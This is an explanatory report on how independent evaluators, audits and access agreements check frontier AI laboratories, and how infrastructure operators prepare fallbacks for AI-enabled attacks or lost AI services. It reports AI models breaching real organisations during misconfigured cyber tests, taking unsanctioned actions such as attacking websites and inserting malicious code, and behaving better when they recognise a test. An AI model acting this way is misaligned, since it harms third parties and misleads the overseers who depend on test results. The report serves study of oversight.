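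US chip restrictions show how much work it takes to enforce a rule abroad. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres without importing any, until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address the loophole. A week later it put restrictions on seven Southeast Asian companies, one of which was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. An inspector could use that information to decide which building to visit, but would still have to find out what the chips there were computing.

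## Independent evaluation

An inspector who counts chips can tell that a company is training a large model, but not what the model will be able to do. To learn that, governments and the public must either trust what the laboratory tells them or rely on independent evaluators. These include nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, companies such as Accenture, and state bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

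### What evaluators can establish

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. In a capability test, an evaluator builds an imitation hospital network on isolated computers and records how far the model gets. If the model breaks in, the evaluator has shown that the model has the ability, but not that customers will be able to use it. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception and cyberattacks, among other things.

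Safeguard testing examines the protections around the model. An evaluator might pose as a criminal and try to get the finished product to help with an attack, or check whether the laboratory's monitor detects an agent overstepping its limits. A single breach shows that the safeguard can fail. If the testers find no breach, they know only that the safeguard held against them for as long as they tried.

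An audit checks the evidence behind a company's claims, such as those in a safety case. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted version, and METR assessed both the report and the redactions. An audit can show that a claim is false or poorly supported, but it can easily miss a danger that the company has made no claim about.

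Embedded evaluators work inside the laboratory, where they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. Apollo Research wants to do embedded work and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because questioning a finished model cannot reveal that its developers left a monitor switched off during training.

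### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a laboratory in one respect and dependent on it in another, so it helps to ask five questions about any arrangement:

- Who pays? The money may come from the laboratory, from donors, from a government or from a common pool.
- Who chooses the questions? A laboratory can get a flattering report by asking only about its strengths.
- Who grants access? Whoever does so decides which models, records and employees the evaluator sees.
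- Who controls publication? A warning that stays inside the company can't help a hospital or a minister.
- Who can act on a bad result? A finding protects nobody unless someone with the power to delay or withdraw the model uses it.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much smaller role.

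OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. It had already tried the idea on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. A rough rating of these arrangements, from weak to strong, looks like this:

| Arrangement | Choice of questions | Access | Publication |
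|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Strong: risks, incidents and company practices | Strong: close to an employee's, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Fairly strong: Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Weak: one chapter of a risk report | Weak: limited to a narrow review | Weak: Anthropic must approve |
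| METR at OpenAI | Partial: METR sets priorities within a training run that OpenAI selected | Partial: samples of saved models, training records and monitoring records | Partial: OpenAI first redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Partial: four agreed questions about whether models work against their developers | Partial: selected models and data, pre-approved staff | Partial: two reports, subject to redaction |
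| Transluce at OpenAI | Partial: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Partial: a few models, selected tests, raw chains of thought | Fairly weak: redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Weak: monitoring and debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear: "deep access" | Partial: Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Partial: the internal monitoring system | Partial: code, documents and some staff, under escort | Weak: a broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |

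In all seven cases, only the laboratory can act directly on the result.

An evaluator's right to publish, however strong, is less useful if the evidence stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might disagree with METR. METR was at least able to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

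Some evaluation reports are less heavily redacted. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo employees will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells them that her team skipped a safety test, but OpenAI won't confirm this and the records are ambiguous, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. However, OpenAI may not demand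 a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. This ban is probably more serious, because these models often have the widest access to the company's systems. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them, but outsiders won't.

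The METR and Redwood pilot is good evidence for embedded evaluation, although its publication terms were poor. In three weeks, two outsiders found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but according to CNA, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary. Both organisations expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

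Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised evaluators in September. She points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back its promise.

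OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but not of the pledge. Transluce, which has little reason to understate its own access, says it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones noticed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI still intends to keep that commitment.

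In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on, according to a person familiar with them. Laboratories have real secrets to protect, but an evaluator may need some of them, such as the details of how a model was trained, to judge the model's risks.

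### Money and staff

Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could therefore lose a client and damage its relationship with a supplier if it wrote a harsh report. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

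Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum investment would be $200 million a year, roughly twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests independence, but a company that might later sell itself to a laboratory has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

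Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Anthropic is giving six researchers from METR employee-level access to assess AI risks. It compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

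The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Laboratories limit who can do the work. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such checks are sensible when an evaluator could take secrets to a rival, but they also let a company exclude somebody it finds troublesome.

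### The UK AI Security Institute

State funding frees an evaluator from depending on fees. The British government allotted £240 million to the institute in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. But the institute has no legal right to test models, and it gets access to them before release through voluntary agreements with the developers, nearly all of them American.

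Those agreements came under strain in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it, the first time it had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

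The United States soon reversed its policy. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* partly credits the reversal to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked.

The institute never lost access completely, since it had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. Still, for a few weeks a foreign government could decide which models a British evaluator saw, and British law gave ministers no way to compel access. Narayan was confident that the tests would continue, but he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest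 AI models, minister says*.

### What a good result leaves open

A capability test can show that a model can do something, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't. A model that fails to break into an imitation hospital network may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also said that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

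Chance adds to the difficulty. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs show nothing wrong is

(1 − f)ⁿ

In tests by the UK institute, models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after 20 runs would have an 18% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. More runs would reduce this problem, but they would not reveal an ability that appears only with a clever prompt the tester hasn't thought of. A determined criminal could spend months looking for such a prompt.

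A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research lists this among the main weaknesses of external testing, and its earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Let b be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and r the proportion of tests that it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the evaluator will measure

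(1 − r) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it does not recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises half of its tests, it will appear to misbehave 1% of the time. If its successor is no better behaved but recognises 90% of the tests, the figure falls to 0.2%, and the successor will look five times safer. The evaluator cannot correct for this without knowing what share of the tests each model recognises, which is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

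Embedded access helps because evaluators can examine what a model did during real work rather than in a test. Apollo will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to undermine their controls during internal use. Staff give the models this work because they need it done, so the models have much less reason to suspect a test. Transluce can read raw chains of thought, which may also reveal that a model believes it is being tested. But records of real use contain only what the company logged, and chains of thought are less revealing in newer models such as Astra.

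### Tests that cause harm

A realistic cyber test gives a capable model convincing targets, often with some of its safeguards off. If the test is misconfigured, the model may attack a real organisation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Misconfigured tests at Meta and Google also led to breaches in 2026.

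ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular. That would make the incidents a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. A laboratory that hires a specialist gains expertise but is also exposed to the specialist's mistakes, as are any competitors that hire the same firm. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, it is hard for laboratories to avoid sharing some of them.

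The UK institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs where models overstepped their limits. In August it announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. Evaluators need to find this behaviour, but a test can reveal it only if the model has an opportunity to overstep its limits, so the test environment must be safe even if the model misbehaves.

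Testers can keep the model off the live internet, have someone watch the run in real time, and agree beforehand who will stop it and who will warn any victim. The dates of the Anthropic incidents suggest that quick detection matters as much as isolation. The crudest remedy is to stop the tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations that summer, which removed the danger from the tests but left outsiders knowing less about its models.

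### Audit laws and the lessons of older audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for routine outside assessment and proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a single system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The contributors include people at METR and Apollo Research, which might well carry out such audits.

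American state legislators have tried several approaches. SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 takes the most direct approach by legally requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits.

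A legal duty to grant access would make evaluators less dependent on laboratories' goodwill, and a register of auditors would make it harder for bad ones to stay in business. The experience of two older industries shows that it also matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule would make it hard for a firm to be both Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner. Accountants also had detailed standards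 for checking Enron's books, whereas Anthropic admits that embedded evaluators have none.

Credit rating agencies are an even closer warning, because the seller of a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. The American commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. SB 813's certificates could create a similar market, since a developer would have good reason to look for a lenient certifier. Suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of failing any one review, and its developer can quietly try three certifiers whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them approves the model is

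1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

even though each certifier is right four times out of five. Legislators could reduce this problem by making developers disclose every review they commission, or by having the state assign the certifier.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors to companies can work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

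The result may not carry over fully to frontier AI. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, whereas a second inspector can check a reading of chimney smoke by measuring it again. Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms. Even so, a common pool would address the conflict of interest that Anthropic acknowledges in its arrangement with Accenture, and laboratories could start one without waiting for a law.

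### Access by consent

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It does not list the power to stop a release, and none of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI has that power or a right to stay. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can tell the public what OpenAI refused, but it can't compel the company to provide access.

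Suppose Apollo finds strong signs in the second month of its four-month pilot that a model is working covertly against its developers. Apollo can warn OpenAI at once, but if OpenAI disagrees, it can release the model while Apollo is still writing its report. This could easily happen, since Astra's release came about four weeks after the first warning signs.

Under the present agreements, a laboratory that dislikes an evaluator's finding can release the model anyway and decline to invite the evaluator back. Giving evaluators a veto would let six unelected researchers block a product worth billions of dollars, and laboratories that still chose their own evaluators would look for agreeable ones. A milder rule would require the laboratory to answer an evaluator's serious objection in writing before releasing the model, and to send the objection and the reply to a regulator that can order a delay.

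## Infrastructure fallbacks

If a laboratory releases a model despite an evaluator's objection and someone uses it to attack a power company, the company's engineers can probably do more than anyone else to limit the harm. Critical infrastructure operators have little say over which AI models exist, but they decide how to keep their services running when one causes trouble.

A fallback is a prepared way to deliver an essential service, perhaps at a lower level, without the system that failed. It differs from a backup copy, which only preserves information. When all of a hospital's computers are down, staff can't look up an allergy in even a perfect copy of the patient records, but they can check it on paper if the hospital prints a short summary for each ward every night.

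A fallback also differs from cyber defence, which tries to keep intruders out or catch them quickly. In August 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American body that helps protect essential services, published the results of mock attacks on two infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that testers at one organisation broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff ever noticing, while staff at the other caught and isolated the first attempt. Two volunteers are a tiny sample, but CISA's leaders have also concluded from wider experience that defences can fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* quotes the agency's acting director as writing in October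 that "there is no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions".

### Six kinds of fallback

Operators need fallbacks for when somebody uses AI to attack them and for when an AI service they rely on fails, gives wrong results or disappears. A fallback that works well in one situation may be useless in the other.

| Fallback | Example | In an attack that uses AI | When an AI service is lost |
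|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Engineers close a substation's switches by hand | Good, if the equipment has hand controls | Good, if staff remember how |
| Isolation from outside networks | A water company disconnects its treatment works from the internet | Good, unless the intruder is already inside | No help, and it cuts off any AI that runs elsewhere |
| Hard-wired safety device | A valve opens mechanically when pressure gets too high | Limits damage, but delivers no service | The same |
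| Second supplier | A bank switches to another company's fraud detector | Weak, if the attack reached the bank itself | Good, if the two suppliers don't fail together |
| Reduced service | A hospital postpones routine operations and keeps its emergency department open | Good for a while | Good for a while |
| Rebuilding from clean copies | Staff reinstall control software on spare machines | Good but slow | Weak, because the operator has no copy of the model |

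A hard-wired device protects the equipment needed to deliver the service later, and it contains no software for attackers to alter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recounts a 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, in which malicious code called Triton targeted the systems that protect human life. Those systems were programmable, unlike a spring-loaded valve. A contributor quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* says more generally that solutions will "often come from non-cyber-oriented approaches".

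Reduced service works best when the operator has decided in advance what to keep. PCAST, which advises the American president on science, recommended national goals that set "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For example, a water company might promise enough water for drinking and for hospitals but none for car washes.

Rebuilding ends the emergency, and the other five fallbacks give operators time to do it. Rebuilding requires offline backups, because an attacker who has been in a network for weeks may have corrupted the ordinary ones. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, tells operators to keep tested copies of software, settings and procedures, and to store spare equipment where staff can get it quickly.

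### Attacks that use AI

On 30 November 2026 CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, but gave no total. CISA said these tools let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but that attackers still use the same techniques and look for the same weaknesses.

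If that is right, old fallbacks still suit the new attacks. An engineer can close a switch by hand whether a person or a program opened it. But operators may need their fallbacks sooner, and many more operators may need them at the same time.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says smaller organisations are now at greater risk. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small water company faced little more than routine automated scanning. Computing is now cheap enough for AI agents to examine that company as closely as a valuable target. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Roth recommends limiting what attackers can reach to the minimum staff need, and withdrawing some online services entirely. These preventive measures also simplify fallbacks, because a company with fewer connections has fewer to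 cut in an emergency.

### The loss of an AI service

An operator can lose an AI service without any attack. The data centre may lose power, an update may make the model unreliable, or the laboratory may withdraw the model because it finds a danger. Since August the European Commission has also been able to order a model off the market. In each case the operator needs another way to do the work the AI did.

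A hospital that disconnects its network to stop an attack also loses its cloud services. If it uses an online model to decide which scans a doctor should read first, staff will lose that help just when they are busiest. An operator therefore needs to know how to work without AI even if it worries only about attacks.

Good fallbacks also make it easier for laboratories and governments to stop a dangerous model. If a thousand hospitals can't function without the model, withdrawing it may injure patients, and the people who have to decide will hesitate. They will hesitate much less if the hospitals can manage for a month on older software. An operator gets little credit for this benefit, since it goes mostly to other people.

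### Repair time and endurance

Let s be the share of normal service that a fallback supplies, F the number of days it lasts, and R the number of days the repair takes. The fallback holds if the repair finishes before it runs out, so that R ≤ F. The loss, in days' worth of normal service, is

(1 − s) × R, if R ≤ F

(1 − s) × F + (R − F), if R > F

Suppose a water company's staff can run the pumps by hand and supply 40% of what people need. After three days they are exhausted and short of chemicals, and the supply stops. If the repair takes two days, people lose 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 days' worth of water. If it takes ten days, they lose 0.6 × 3 over the first three days and all of the next seven, or 8.8 days' worth. A repair that takes five times as long therefore causes more than seven times the loss.

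The best way to improve the fallback depends on how long repairs take. If repairs take two days, making the fallback last longer than three days doesn't reduce the company's loss, but raising the supply from 40% to 60% cuts the loss from 1.2 to 0.8 days of normal supply. If repairs take ten days, the same increase only cuts the loss from 8.8 to 8.2 days, while making the fallback last all ten days at 40% cuts it to 6.

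The formula treats every litre of water as equally valuable, so it understates what a good fallback can do. A company that can supply 40% and sends it to hospitals and homes first will prevent most of the serious harm. This is why the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a July guide written with partner agencies abroad, tells operators to identify critical customers and set a target for each service, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day.

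### Fifty sites at once

One damaged waterworks can borrow engineers from its neighbours. If 50 sites with the same three-day fallback fail together, the neighbours need their engineers too. With c crews, each taking r days per site, the number of sites repaired in time is

c × ⌊F / r⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With crews for five sites at a time and two days for each repair, that is 5 × 1. Five sites are repaired in time, and the other 45 run out.

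The last five sites wait 20 days, and each loses 18.8 days' worth of service. All 50 sites together lose 492 days' worth, compared with 60 if every site had its own crew. Doubling the number of crews would save only ten sites in total, while either doubling the endurance to six days or cutting the repair time to one day would save 15. All three changes together would give the crews capacity to repair 60 sites in time, enough for all 50.

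The shortage of crews is realistic. In the July guide, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators in a crisis will compete for equipment vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. A contract for priority repair gives a water company no advantage over the others if all 50 have one. A government could at least decide beforehand who goes first, so that a hospital's water supply is restored before a brewery's.

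AI tools that help attackers reach more organisations would increase the number of sites needing repair, but not the number of repair crews. Defenders may use AI to find faults and write fixes faster, which would help with damaged software but do little for a burnt-out pump or a transformer that takes months to replace.

### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and CrowdStrike

Three well-documented failures show how much fallbacks can vary in practice. None of them involved frontier AI.

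On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Operators saw their own control systems switching off substations. The companies sent staff to the substations, who restored power by hand within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully operational more than two months later, but the companies could keep running their networks manually because the equipment had hand controls and staff knew how to use them. A more automated grid with fewer staff might well have done worse.

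Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, found on 19 March 2019 that ransomware had encrypted computers across its business. Hydro refused to pay the ransom to unlock its files and rebuilt its systems from backups. Meanwhile, its factories switched to manual working and paper, and some retired employees came back to help run the machines the old way. The smelters kept running almost normally. Output in the division that makes shaped aluminium products fell to about half its usual level, but a week later most units were back to 70–80%. By July, Hydro estimated the cost so far at 550 to 650 million kroner, more than $60 million.

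On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one by one. According to a later study, 759 of 2,232 American hospitals had service disruptions that day. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

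CrowdStrike's failure is the nearest real equivalent of the 50 sites. CrowdStrike fixed the cause in little more than an hour, but repairing the affected computers took days. The faulty product was a cyber defence, so it took down organisations that had bought it for protection. A laboratory that sent a faulty model update to thousands of customers might be able to repair it centrally, which would be faster. But by then some customers would have acted on wrong answers and would have to check those decisions by hand.

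### Skills that fade without use

Manual operation depends on people who can still do the work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to erode their skills. Designers automate the routine tasks and leave a person to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. That person gets little practice at running the plant by hand and loses the skill over the years. They also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally.

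Bainbridge added that operators need to know what the plant has been doing as well as how to control it. In her time, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has been watching an automatic system may lack that feel when an alarm sounds. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

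Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this effect with AI. They studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics that had begun using it to point out suspicious growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

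A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short time, but the study doesn't prove that the AI caused it. The researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Experienced doctors are unlikely to lose a skill in three months, but they could easily get into the habit of waiting for the AI to point things out. That habit might disappear after a few days without the AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to recover.

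Either would weaken a fallback in its first days. If unpractised staff at the water company supply 25% of need instead of 40%, and take three days instead of two to make the repair, the loss rises from 1.2 days' worth of service to 2.25.

The obvious remedy is for doctors to practise working without AI, as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Hospitals have fewer good simulators, and if AI does help doctors find growths, real patients examined without it during practice get slightly worse care so that others will get better care in an outage. A hospital could reduce this harm by having doctors record their own findings before the AI shows its answer.

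The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the American Hospital Association now offer US hospitals a free self-assessment of whether they could still provide care during a cyber-related outage, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*.

### Preparing to disconnect

The most detailed official advice on fallbacks concerns isolation. Australia launched CI Fortify in October 2025, and CISA launched an American version in May 2026. Both programmes focus on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. Australia wants operators to be able to run vital systems for three months without any outside connection, while CISA's target is weeks to months.

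Governments wrote this advice mainly with state-sponsored hackers and war in mind. In advice quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict, telecommunications, the internet and suppliers will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control networks. These assumptions are also sensible for a serious attack by AI agents.

The July guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sets out six steps:

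1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
2. Identify critical customers and decide how much each of them needs.
3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access.
5. Build points at which staff can cut those connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

In the guide's example plan, an imaginary electricity company disconnects in stages as a threat grows. It first blocks remote workers from the control systems, then stops staff on its own premises from reaching them through other networks. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks. It then drops the less important links to other companies' control networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely.

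Without this preparation, an operator may have to stop a service that still works. In 2021 criminals breached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the east coast had fuel shortages for a week. If the company had been confident that it could isolate the pipeline's control systems from the office computers, it might have kept the pipeline running.

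Disconnecting control systems is difficult because they depend on outside services that are easy to overlook. A pump controller may get the time from the internet. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* gives the example of licensing servers, which confirm that a customer has paid for a program. A company might have a clean copy of its control software but be unable to start it because the licence check fails.

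Only a full test will reliably find such problems, because cutting off systems one at a time may miss the links between them. A control-systems expert at CISA warned in September that operators can't know whether a plan works until they have tried it on the whole system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. CISA is assessing how well organisations can isolate and recover, and will use the results to write new recovery guidance. Until it publishes the results, there is little public evidence on how many operators could meet either country's target.

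Isolation also does nothing about an intruder who is already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security firm Xage, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. His firm has an interest in selling further controls, but he is right, and the official advice partly reflects this by pairing isolation with recovery. Disconnecting may still stop an intruder from receiving instructions or sending out stolen data, but the operator will then need clean copies to rebuild from.

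The speed of attacks is a newer problem. MeriTalk reports that research by the software company Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. CISA advises organisations to name in advance who has authority to contain an attack, and the July guide recommends that they also fix the trigger for each stage of isolation.

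An operator could go further and let software carry out the first stages. Blocking remote workers for an hour on a false alarm is only a nuisance, so it is reasonable to automate that step. Cutting a power company off from its neighbours might itself cause a blackout, so a person should probably make that decision, even if it takes longer.

### Dependence between AI, power and cloud services

In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky examine what happens when essential services build AI into their core operations. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They think the stakes are higher now. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty AI-enabled control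 system at a utility may cut off the power.

AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. Power grids, transport and communications increasingly use AI, and AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure in one can therefore spread to the other and back. For example, a power company might rely on an online model to plan how to restart its grid after a blackout. If the model runs in a data centre on that grid, the company may have to restart the grid without it. The data centre will have generators, but they need fuel, which will be in high demand during a blackout.

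In July 2022, the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, failed and cut off more than 12 million customers. Rogers engineers had trouble communicating because they relied on the network they were trying to repair. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card payments, also depended on Rogers, so its payments stopped across the country. Interac later added a second supplier.

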